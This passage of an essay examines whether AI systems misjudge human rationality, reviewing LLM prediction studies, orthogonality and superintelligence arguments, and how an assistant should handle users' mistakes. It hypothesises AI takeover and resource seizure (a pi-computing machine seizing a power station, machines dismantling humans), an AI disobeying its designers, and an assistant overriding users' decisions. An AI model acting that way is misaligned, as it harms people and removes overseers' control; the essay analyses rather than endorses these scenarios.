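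Liu and colleagues then compared the predictions with a simple rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The other models' correlations ranged from 0.57 for the smallest Llama to 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the more capable models generally predicted that people would follow the rule more closely.

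The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 probably exaggerates the difference. GPT-4o gave one answer to each problem, whereas the human figure uses the share of people who chose each gamble. If a majority of people chose the better gamble on every problem, but that majority was 55% on some problems and 95% on others, their correlation with an all-or-nothing rule would still be below 1.

Even so, GPT-4o was often wrong about people. Its step-by-step predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with their choices. When it answered without reasoning, the figure was 0.48, so expecting people to follow the rule was at least better than the model's quick guesses. (Those could be very crude. GPT-4 Turbo's quick answers seemed at times to ignore the probabilities altogether.)

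### What expected value leaves out

The paper's title treats expected value as the standard of rationality, but a perfectly rational person can depart from it. Suppose a woman can have $45 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble pays $50 on average, so she would take it if she were maximizing expected value. But she may value each extra dollar less than the one before. If she values a sum of money by its square root, the certain $45 is worth √45, or about 6.7, and the gamble is worth ½ × √100, or 5, so she takes the $45.

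She made no mistake, since she understood the odds, chose what was worth more to her, and has coherent preferences. If GPT-4o predicts that she will gamble, its estimate of how she values money is wrong, even though its estimate of how well she reasons may be accurate.

A defender of the rule could answer that the sums are too small for this excuse. If she has $10,000 in savings and applies the square root to everything she owns, the certain $45 has a value of about 100.22 and the gamble about 100.25, so she should gamble. This objection is fair against people who say they think about their total wealth, but coherence doesn't require anyone to think about a $45 prize that way.

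Some of the human departures from the rule are surely errors too, since people misjudge probabilities and lose concentration. The figure of 0.48 combines these errors with people's attitudes to risk, and we can't tell from the data how much comes from each. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) avoids part of this problem with a looser standard. It counts a decision as rational if it maximises the expected value of *some* function that rises with profit, so the woman who takes the $45 would count as rational. It applies this standard to the models themselves and finds that their decisions about which contracts to accept roughly fit their own estimates of their chances of success.

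People seem to make the same assumption about one another. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, in which people expected others to be less cautious than themselves where most people are cautious, and less bold where most people are bold. Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict other people's answers to the 9,831 problems, so we don't know whether GPT-4o overestimates people's rationality more than we do.

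### From choices to preferences

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from what people choose to what they like. They gave the models 47 decisions from an earlier psychology experiment and asked them to judge how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Someone who takes a red candy when she could have had a blue and a green one together probably likes red a good deal. If the items are electric shocks, the same choice is very weak evidence of what she likes, since most people would rather have one shock than two.

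GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's rankings at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. Both sets of rankings were also close to what we would get by assuming that people usually choose what they value most. Nobody can infer values from behaviour without some assumption of this kind, and the models appear to have learned roughly the one that people use.

The assumption works well for candies. But a model that applied it strictly to the gym member would conclude that she prefers her sofa to the gym. HumaneAutomation worried that an AI would notice human irrationality and hold it against us, but an AI that overestimated our rationality would instead mistake her lapses for her values.

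Models can also infer a preference from choices that don't show one. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who wanted more money would make the same choices, even with no preference for Tenits. Yet in every answer the researchers reviewed, GPT-4o inferred that people preferred Tenits. Both models then tended to favour Tenits in their own choices.

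### How models play against people

The guessing game described earlier, in which the winner comes closest to two-thirds of the average, gives a more indirect measure. A player who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. If she thinks they will all work that out, she picks 22. One more step brings her to 15, and enough steps bring her to 0. If she is trying to win, her guess therefore shows how far she expects the others to carry the reasoning.

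Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play 16 versions of the game, 50 times each. One version copied an experiment from 1995 in which groups of up to 18 undergraduates guessed 36.73 on average. The last column below multiplies each model's guess by one and a half, to give the average that would make it the right guess:

| Model | Average guess | Average that would suit it |
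|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 4 |

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. All five models guessed lower than the students, but so should anyone trying to beat those students, since the best guess against them was about 24. The two GPT models were nearly right. Claude and Gemini overestimated the students, and Llama overestimated them far more.

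The GPT models could also underestimate how rational people are. Guesses by audiences at game theory conferences had averaged 18.98, so the best guess against them was about 13. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini guessed around 21, as if they were playing against ordinary students.

All these guesses are harder to interpret because the instructions told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that guessed 22 may have been imitating a student instead of predicting what students would do.

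Kim gave no such instruction. In October 2025, 21 of the 28 models guessed a median of 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. These guesses imply that people are less rational than AIs, whereas the models in the other study overestimated how rational people are. The two findings are compatible, because a model can rank people below AIs and still overestimate them. A guess of 20 suits an average of 30, which is well above the 0 implied for AIs but below the students' actual average of 36.73 in 1995.

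How much the models overestimate people's rationality depends on the people. In another experiment that Alekseenko and colleagues copied, first-year economics students averaged 29.31, and a guess of 20 would have been almost perfect against them.

Kim's models may also have overestimated AIs. If all 28 had played one another, each making its average guess against AIs, the overall average would have been about 8.6 and the target about 5.8, so a model that guessed 5 would have beaten one that guessed 0.

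### Whether this is self-awareness

Kim interprets the results as evidence that 21 of the models are self-aware, and defines self-awareness as reasoning differently depending on the type of opponent. By that definition, a chess player shows self-awareness if he sets simple traps for beginners but not for grandmasters. Doing this shows that he has beliefs about beginners and grandmasters, but it doesn't require any particular beliefs about himself.

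Kim did include a comparison that bears more directly on the question, describing the opponents as "other AI models" in some prompts and "AI models like you" in others. The typical difference in guesses was zero. That may have hidden an effect, because 12 of the 21 models already guessed 0 against other AIs and couldn't go lower, and 20 of the 21 had a slightly lower average guess when the opponents were "like you". But the average difference was about one point, and a model could produce it by treating "like you" as a hint that the opponents were advanced, without examining its own reasoning.

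A model might also recall the answer instead of working it out. Economists have written about this game for three decades, so the models' training data probably includes its textbook answer of 0. Alekseenko and colleagues got broadly similar results when they disguised the game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. That makes word-for-word recall less likely, but a model could still recognise the game.

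### Newer models and real people

The models in these studies are old by late-2026 standards. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, against records of real people playing the guessing game. The best models won 17% of their sessions. How good that is depends on the size of the groups, so the comparison between models is more informative. GPT-4.1, from 2025, was among those that won 17%, while the most capable version of GPT-5.6 won 10%, so more capable models weren't reliably better at predicting what people would guess.

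In other tests, the models predicted what people would do in economic games or how they would answer personality questions. Claude Opus 5 predicted the human average fairly well, and better than the other leading models, but it underestimated how much people differ. Its predictions varied only about half as much as people's answers did. A model with this fault could be right about human rationality on average and still misjudge someone who reasons unusually well or badly.

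People also beat language models in Colonel Blotto, a game where players divide their troops among several battlefields and win each one where they send more than their opponent. No division is best against every opponent, so players have to anticipate one another. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that the models often submitted simple, stereotyped divisions, while people relied more often on rules of thumb that suited their opponents.

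Training may partly explain why language models predict that people will behave so sensibly. A base model has only learned to continue text. Further training teaches it to give answers that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version with this further training. Both predicted more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

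In one-round games, the further-trained versions gave the better predictions about four times as often as the base models, and with simple gambles about twice as often. Their predictions for the one-round games were closer to game-theoretic solutions, which are also fairly close to what people do in such games. In games with several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the extra training makes a model predict the behaviour people endorse rather than what they do. If so, a model that overestimates human rationality may be reproducing our own idea of how we ought to behave.

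### The models' own biases

Language models also make some of the mistakes that people make. When only two people play the guessing game, a player who guesses 0 can never lose, because two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one. Only 10% of undergraduates chose 0 in the original experiment. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the five models' explanations, and it found none that used this argument.

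Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models from four companies questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to revise an estimate given new evidence, the stronger models gave more rational answers. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got all ten. On six questions about preferences, however, the stronger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

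In one pair of questions of this second kind, someone who has just received $1,000 can take another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000. Someone who has just received $2,000 can give back $500 for certain or face an even chance of losing $1,000. Both people are choosing between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain sum in the first case and gamble in the second.

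No way of valuing total wealth, including by its square root, can explain this, so Bini and colleagues class the human pattern as irrational. A person who minds losing money more than she enjoys gaining it could still defend her answers. The models' progress on beliefs is clearly an improvement, but their increasingly human-like preferences are a decline only if we assume such preferences are errors.

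Yechiam and Tarabeih show how easily a model's answers can come to reflect this dislike of losses. Without a paper summary in its prompt, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times the weight of equal gains. After it was given the summary of a paper that reported a strong dislike of losses in people, it gave them 1.79 times the weight, even though the paper presents that dislike as a bias. But the prompt had told it to answer using only the information provided, so it may just have been following instructions.

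In another experiment, which doesn't have that problem, the researchers described an invented study to the models and then asked for their own decisions. In some versions most people avoided losses, and in others most took gambles freely. GPT-4o and Qwen both leaned towards the behaviour described. The size of the invented study, 10,583 participants or 43, made almost no difference.

More recent models also show such effects. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more consistent.

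Some of these shifts are sensible, since wanting a treat is a reason to buy the better jam. The effect of paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account is harder to justify, since the buyer keeps any unspent balance either way. The gift card still raised the rate of premium choices by 36%, the smallest of the five effects Sun and colleagues measured.

### Beliefs about people and concern for them

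Kim warns that models which rate people as less rational may discount human input or dominate joint decisions. This could happen, but Kim's experiment didn't test it. A model that guesses 20 against humans uses its estimate of their rationality to win a game, and the same estimate would be just as useful for helping them. The gambling experiments covered what people would choose, but not how much getting it mattered to them.

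None of these studies shows a model giving human values less weight. To test for this, researchers would have to keep a person's wishes the same and vary only how well she reasons. They could tell a model that a woman wants her Tuesday evenings free for choir, and ask it to draw up a rota for her and her colleagues. In half the trials, they would add that she is bad at judging probabilities and has wasted $600 on a gym. Neither fact affects how much she wants to sing, so if the model gave her fewer free Tuesdays in those trials, it would be giving her wishes less weight because she reasons poorly.

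## Whether a more rational agent would disregard human values

If a language model did give her fewer free Tuesdays, we would learn something about that model and its training. The argument about AI needs the more general claim that any fully rational agent gives irrational values no weight. We can grant for now that human values are irrational and ask whether such an agent would ignore them. An agent designed to serve people has an obvious reason not to, so agents not designed for that purpose are a better test.

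### An agent with unrelated aims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a superintelligence that values nothing except calculating the decimal places of pi. It illustrates his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, along which a point can move independently.)

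The thesis has limits. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom is also talking about which minds are possible, and some of them may be unlikely or hard to build. Most importantly, he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction and planning. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could be very good at both, whether or not his indifference is irrational. *General purpose intelligence* therefore treats the thesis as related to Hume's view about reason and morality, but narrower. Someone who thinks Hume was wrong can still accept the thesis, since a machine might plan very well but lack whatever it takes to see which ends are worth pursuing.

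Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by rewarding certain results. Researchers can train a system to collect almost any kind of reward very well, including silly ones. Some systems have learned to move in circles forever in a video game because this kept earning points. Dung leaves open whether training with any reward could produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

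*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios in which a more rational agent disregards human values highly unrealistic, because intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs, and those needs determine what it learns. That may be right about animals, but a spider's needs also determine what it learns, and nothing in them makes it care about flies. Similarly, an AI whose intelligence depended on its values could still have values that give no weight to humans.

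The pi machine would take an interest in human irrationality for practical reasons. Suppose it needs electricity from a town's power station, and can either run the town's hospital in exchange or seize the station. Measured in trillions of digits, the bargain is worth 10 if the townspeople keep it and −5 if they break it, while seizing the station is worth 6. If the machine thinks they will keep the bargain with probability q, the bargain's expected value is

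10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5,

which is more than 6 only if q is above 11/15, or about 73%. If the townspeople are too impulsive to keep agreements, they lose their power station.

But suppose that seizing the station is worth 12. The machine then seizes it even if q is 1. Being perfectly reliable would not make the townspeople any safer, because the machine uses their wishes only to predict what they will do.

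A rational agent can also be unreliable. A perfectly rational but selfish town would break the bargain as soon as it gained by doing so, whereas a town with a stubborn sense of honour might keep it even when that left the town worse off. Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt keeping its word as a final goal, and let others check that it had this goal, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. HumaneAutomation complained about people squabbling over honour in Kashmir, but the pi machine might find people worth trading with only because they cared about honour.

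Bostrom argues that such a machine would harm us whenever doing so would get it more digits, because almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and remove threats. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea don't establish a version strong enough to show that AI threatens human survival.

### An agent that questions its aims

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that a superintelligence would keep a pointless goal. They accept that purely instrumental intelligence can serve any goal. But people who fear superintelligence usually imagine a mind like ours but much better, and minds like ours can step back and ask what they are doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

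Müller and Cannon apply this to a machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. To reach either conclusion, it has to think about things beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should stop before it reaches "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They suspect that any machine that can think broadly enough to threaten us could also question its goal.

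In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the machine could consider this thought but would probably reject it. Its only standard for judging whether another goal would be better is winning at Go. It would therefore switch goals only if doing so would win it more games, which is almost never the case. In one of the rare, odd exceptions, Häggström imagines a powerful AI that threatens to smash a paperclip-making machine unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

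People revise their goals, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent being couldn't do the same. Häggström suspects that people do this because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, so they try out different ones. The law student who discovers that she mainly wanted her father's approval fits this explanation. A man who starts to care about distant strangers after reading about a famine is harder to explain this way, unless he already cared about suffering in general.

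Häggström also admits that his reply is a little circular. It assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else, which is part of what is in dispute. He thinks the reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then act on. He calls this combination of conditions the Moral Realism Tall Order.

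Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If these opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. But Dung thinks believers in objective moral truths are more likely than others to deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate, so the share is probably smaller.

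Even the view about motivation may help less than it seems to, because according to Dung it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A machine could write excellent essays on why killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and the view's defenders would conclude only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

### Correct values that leave people out

If a machine did discover which ends are worth pursuing, and pursued them, it might well reject some of ours. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, which seems a moral catastrophe if chickens feel pain and fear. The machine might therefore object to a family's wish for cheap roast chicken every Sunday.

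The family do get their chicken every week, however, so the machine would be objecting to what they want rather than to any failure to get it. Or consider a plantation owner in 1850 who ran his estate at a steady profit, and a man he enslaved, who tried to escape four times with poor plans and never got far. A machine that weighted people's ends by how well they pursued them would side with the owner, but a machine that understood which ends were worth pursuing would not.

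A machine with correct values could still be dangerous to us. The philosopher Tim Mulgan, in *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press), suggests one way superintelligences might all come to share the same values. Whatever their goals, they would want knowledge, and in trying to understand the universe they might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that changes what they want. Mulgan warns that even superintelligences designed to be friendly might "one day realise that we do not matter at all".

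We couldn't count on stopping or even understanding a more rational agent. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI that discovered objective moral values would be obliged to disobey designers who demanded something else. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) adds that such an AI's ethics might be as far beyond us as ours is beyond ants.

Müller and Cannon concede that there are some arguments for thinking human extinction ethically best. Häggström describes one possibility, which Bostrom has considered. If pleasure were all that mattered, the best thing to do with any lump of matter would be to arrange it into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are surely far from that, so a machine with correct values would take us apart. (Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the other hundred billion galaxies.)

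In this example, the machine gives our pleasure the same weight as anyone else's. It kills us because it can get more pleasure out of the same atoms, and it would also kill people who always followed through on their plans.

### Three judgements

A machine that "sees us as irrational" could be making any of three judgements:

- People choose poorly, given what they want.
- What they want is not worth having.
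- Their interests don't count.

The man who planned his escapes badly chose poorly, but the freedom he wanted was worth having. The plantation owner chose efficiently, but his wish to keep slaves was terrible and deserves no weight. It would still matter if he had appendicitis, so a person's interests count even when his ends are bad. The pi machine might agree that people choose poorly, but it could do so without judging whether their ends are worth having, and it behaves as if their interests didn't count.

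Some philosophers would tie a person's moral status to her abilities. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes accounts on which beings with greater cognitive or emotional capacities may have higher moral status. On these accounts, conscious machines with superhuman capacities might have a stronger claim than people to scarce resources. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. One is similar to these accounts, while another is to protect beings whose sentience is low or uncertain. Van Belle says there is no empirical evidence for any of the eight. Still, if rationality is one of the capacities that matter, less rational people might have lower moral status.

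Even if a being counts for less, it does not follow that it counts for nothing. On these accounts, a being's rank also depends on its capacities, and the gym member has the capacity to plan even if she skips the gym on Tuesday. A superintelligence that outranked her because of its greater capacities would also outrank a perfectly rational woman, who would still have a human memory and think at a human speed.

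### Babies, and a man who refused an operation

Few people think that those who choose badly matter less. A baby can hardly choose means to an end. A nurse who has to vaccinate a screaming baby overrides the baby's objections, but still tries to make the injection hurt as little as possible. The nurse would take the same care with someone with advanced dementia, who won't become rational again, which suggests that babies don't matter only because they will grow up to be rational.

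A defender of the argument could reply that it concerns values, and that a baby has interests but hardly any values. Adults who can't make their own decisions are a closer comparison. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids treating someone as unable to decide merely because she decides unwisely. If she can't decide, others must act in her best interests, which includes considering her wishes, beliefs and values.

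In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge Peter Jackson had to rule on whether doctors could amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man who would probably die within two weeks without the operation. Mr B didn't want it. He had paranoid schizophrenia, heard the voices of angels, and couldn't weigh up the decision for himself. The hospital's lawyer argued that the views of someone in his condition should in principle carry less weight.

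Jackson agreed only that Mr B didn't have the final say, as a patient of sound mind would. People with a mental disability care about their wishes and values as much as anyone else, so Jackson thought it wrong to apply an "automatic discount" to their views. He visited Mr B in hospital, talked to him for over an hour, and refused to let the doctors operate against his will.

Jackson accepted that some wishes should carry little weight or none, and that a delusion can be a good reason to give a wish less weight. But someone has to examine the particular wish to find out whether it is. In this case, both the hospital and Mr B's legal representative accepted that a person of sound mind could reasonably have refused the amputation.

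The premise is supposed to hold for every fully rational agent. So even if a machine needn't share an English judge's outlook, anyone who defends the premise has to say what mistake in reasoning Jackson and the nurse have made. It is hard to think of one, since the nurse knows that the baby can't plan.

### Nothing definite to weigh

The best argument for the premise is that an agent that tries to give people's preferences some weight may be unable to do so when those preferences are incoherent. Suppose the gym member and two neighbours can have only one gym on their street, and a machine has to choose the one with the highest total value to all three. It needs a number for how much each person values each gym. But the gym member prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three numbers can represent those preferences. The machine leaves her out because it has no numbers for her to add to the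 total.

A more rational agent could first make a person's preferences consistent, but it would have to choose which ones to change. Forethought doubts there is a single correct way to do this if there are no objective moral truths. An agent that used its own favourite method might end up weighing its own preferences instead of the person's. Häggström thinks it is debatable whether people have final goals at all. If they don't, an agent that ignored human final goals wouldn't be leaving anything out.

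This argument is reasonable for the three gyms, but it doesn't extend very far. She prefers any of the gyms to a broken leg, and every sensible way of making her preferences consistent would preserve that, so unclear wishes couldn't excuse a machine that broke her leg.

Even her cyclic preferences can affect the result. Suppose the machine compares the gyms two at a time and lets the majority decide. One neighbour ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them B, A, C. They disagree about A and B, so her preference for A settles that comparison. Both prefer A to C, so they outvote her preference for C. Gym A therefore beats both of the others.

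Majority voting can fail to produce a winner even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Suppose one neighbour ranks the gyms A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As a group they have the same cycle as the gym member, though each neighbour's own preferences are coherent. If a cycle were enough reason to give her preferences no weight, the machine would have to ignore the neighbours' preferences as well.

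## What an AI that serves people should do about their mistakes

An AI that gives weight to people's wishes still has to decide what to do when people act against those wishes. Suppose the gym member has an AI assistant with access to her calendar and bank account. In April she paid $70 for the gym and went twice. The assistant could remind her, argue with her, cancel the membership or say nothing. Which would help depends on why she isn't going more often.

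### Matching the response to the cause

If the gym member has a false belief, the assistant should tell her the facts. She may expect to go nine or ten times in May, as people DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed in a shopping mall did on average. If she goes only twice again, paying $10 a visit would cost her $20 instead of the $70 for a monthly membership. The assistant can tell her this without judging whether fitness is worth having.

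If her will is weak, information won't help much, because she already knows how seldom she goes. She may need a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes her for backing out. For example, she could ask the assistant on Monday to book a class that charges a fee if she doesn't turn up. In the earlier calculation of her present bias, going on Tuesday was worth −2 to her when the time came, so an immediate penalty worth 3 for staying at home would change her choice. But the gym experiment by Carrera and colleagues suggests that accepting such an arrangement is weak evidence of wanting it, so the assistant should start with a small penalty and check with her again.

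If a user skips the gym for choir practice, a penalty would be a poor response because it would favour fitness even if she cares more about choir. The assistant should ask which matters more to her this month. It might also find a Thursday gym class that lets her do both.

If she simply prefers the sofa, the assistant should leave her alone, though it could offer once to cancel the membership, since she is paying $70 for something she doesn't want.

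Each response can do harm if the diagnosis is wrong. If a woman prefers the sofa, a penalty charges her for doing what she likes. If she has weak will, reminding her how seldom she goes may only make her feel worse. If she has misjudged her attendance, leaving her alone costs her $50 a month. Since her behaviour fits all four diagnoses, the assistant will often have to guess or ask her.

### Overriding and asking

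Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that she has kept the membership by mistake, and it can cancel without asking. If it is right, she gains 10 units of whatever she values. If it is wrong, she loses 40, perhaps because she was about to start using the pool for a bad knee and can't rejoin at her old rate. The expected result of cancelling is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5.

So it would be better to do nothing, even though she has probably made a mistake. Cancelling is better only if the assistant is more than 80% sure that she has.

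Now suppose it can ask her first, at a cost of 1 for the interruption. If her answer is reliable, it will cancel only when the membership really is a mistake, and the expected result is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6.

When an assistant can ask, it should also be surer before acting alone. If it is 90% sure, cancelling at once would gain 5 on average, but asking would gain 8. It should skip the question only if it is more than 97.5% sure.

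These figures are invented, and different ones would lead to different advice. If she could restore the membership with one message, her loss from a wrong cancellation might be 3 instead of 40. Cancelling first would then gain her 6.1 on average, slightly more than asking. Similarly, few people want an assistant to ask them about each piece of junk mail.

Her answer may also be unreliable. The table shows what happens if the assistant asks and then does whatever she says:

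| How she answers | Expected result |
|---|---|
| She is always right | 6 |
| She denies half of her real mistakes, but never admits to one she hasn't made | 2.5 |
| She admits every real mistake, but half the time also agrees when there is none | 0 |
| She always agrees that she has made a mistake | −6 |

If she denies a real mistake, she is no worse off than before, apart from the interruption, but agreeing that she made a mistake when she hasn't leaves her 40 worse off. With these stakes, the assistant should worry more about a person who agrees too easily than about a stubborn one. If it knows that she agrees with everything, it learns nothing from her answer and should leave the membership alone.

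Some people probably agree too easily, like the participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment who seemed to follow whatever rule they saw. So the wording of the question matters. "What are your plans for the gym this summer?" should get a more reliable answer than "Shall I fix your mistake?"

### What she would have chosen without the error

Economists have considered a more ambitious approach: working out what a person would have chosen if she had made no errors, and treating that as what is good for her. They used to rely on people's actual choices. Thoma (2020) notes that this older approach is attractive because it reflects humility about other people's interests, but that it has problems when people choose differently in different contexts for no apparent reason.

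In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject much of the newer approach, which they call "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The best-known users of this approach are Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* recommends steering people towards choices that make them better off "as judged by themselves". Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

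They also argue that some steering is unavoidable. Cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and the director has to put something at the front. She can't give them what they would have chosen anyway, because what they choose depends on how she arranges the food.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest one. We can safely assume they would rather pay less.

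But many cases have no such obvious standard. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash, so it is hard to see why the mug should be worth twice as much to the second group. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another study, workers ordered free snacks for the following week, and were more likely to choose unhealthy ones if they ordered in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. The time of day seems a bad reason for ordering a chocolate bar a week ahead, but that doesn't mean a healthier snack was the right choice.

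Infante and colleagues think that purification relies on a strange picture of a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with its decisions. Economists describe the shell in detail but don't explain how the agent inside thinks. If we took away a worker's hunger, habits and limited attention, there might be no fact about which snack he would order.

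A defender of purification can give up the idea of an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes to explain purification through structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's attitudes, rather than through her reasoning. (An "Econ" is the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) We would then ask which preferences fit together, without assuming that an agent inside her had already worked them out. This makes the psychology less mysterious. But a student could coherently value the mug at $3.12 or at $7.12, so coherence alone can't tell us which value to use.

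Not everyone who accepts purification wants to act on it. Hausman endorses it as a way to measure welfare, but according to Infante and colleagues he has serious reservations about nudges as a policy. *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), their reply to him, also acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse behavioural economists' approach to welfare.

The assistant can compare the gym member's forecast of her attendance with what happens, and she would surely rather not pay $50 for nothing, so the forecast is like the energy tariff. How much weight she should give on Monday to being tired on Tuesday is more like the price of the mug. An assistant that claimed to know what she would want without her present bias might only be choosing the answer it preferred.

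### Whether people want a rational delegate

Another approach is to ask people in advance whether they want something more consistent to choose for them. Herweg and colleagues ran a small test of this in Bonn, although participants delegated to a rule such as transitivity, not to a person or an AI. The 237 participants in the main experiment accepted a rule 61% of the time, even though they didn't know which gambles it would apply to. They could reconsider after seeing what the rule would have chosen in place of their own choices, but they kept to their first decision about 90% of the time.

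People were fairly willing to delegate, but those who broke the rules often wanted to go on breaking them. Herweg and colleagues could place fewer than half of the participants in a clear group. Going by their percentages, 26 people never broke a rule. Another 26 broke at least one, and each time they accepted the rule in the end and corrected their choices. The largest group, 55 people, broke at least one rule, and each time they rejected it in the end and still broke it. An assistant that enforced the rules on everyone would give the second group what they wanted and overrule the third.

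Willingness to delegate may also depend on how researchers describe it. In the version closest to Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants accepted the same four rules 64% of the time, compared with 85% in the original. Herweg and colleagues suggest that calling the rules "choice assistants" may have made them less appealing. A company could probably persuade more users to accept correction just by giving it a better name.

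These participants were delegating choices between gambles with prizes of at most €60. We can't assume they would feel the same about delegating decisions about their evenings or their marriages.

### Handing over one's judgement

Some people already ask AI systems to make decisions of that kind. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone values, the study mostly measured the potential for these outcomes.

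Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in only about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), for example where the AI confirmed a delusion about being followed. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When they included moderate cases, the rate for any of the three kinds of distortion was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software.

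They found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following an AI's advice may never tell it. But an AI model classified the conversations, and although more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

In the cases of harmful action, people typically sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had written. Some regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me". A message could be tactful and well argued and still not be what the sender wanted to say.

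Users who rated their conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were worse than usual, though, when users seemed to have already acted or judged against their own values. So a developer that trained an assistant to earn immediate approval might teach it to take over people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour to test the kind of scoring model that developers use in training. The model's scores neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor discouraged it.

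Some users told the AI "you know better than me". Like the woman in the last row of the table, they will probably repeat the AI's opinion if it asks whether they have made a mistake. It would do better to give them the facts and hear what they think before offering a view.

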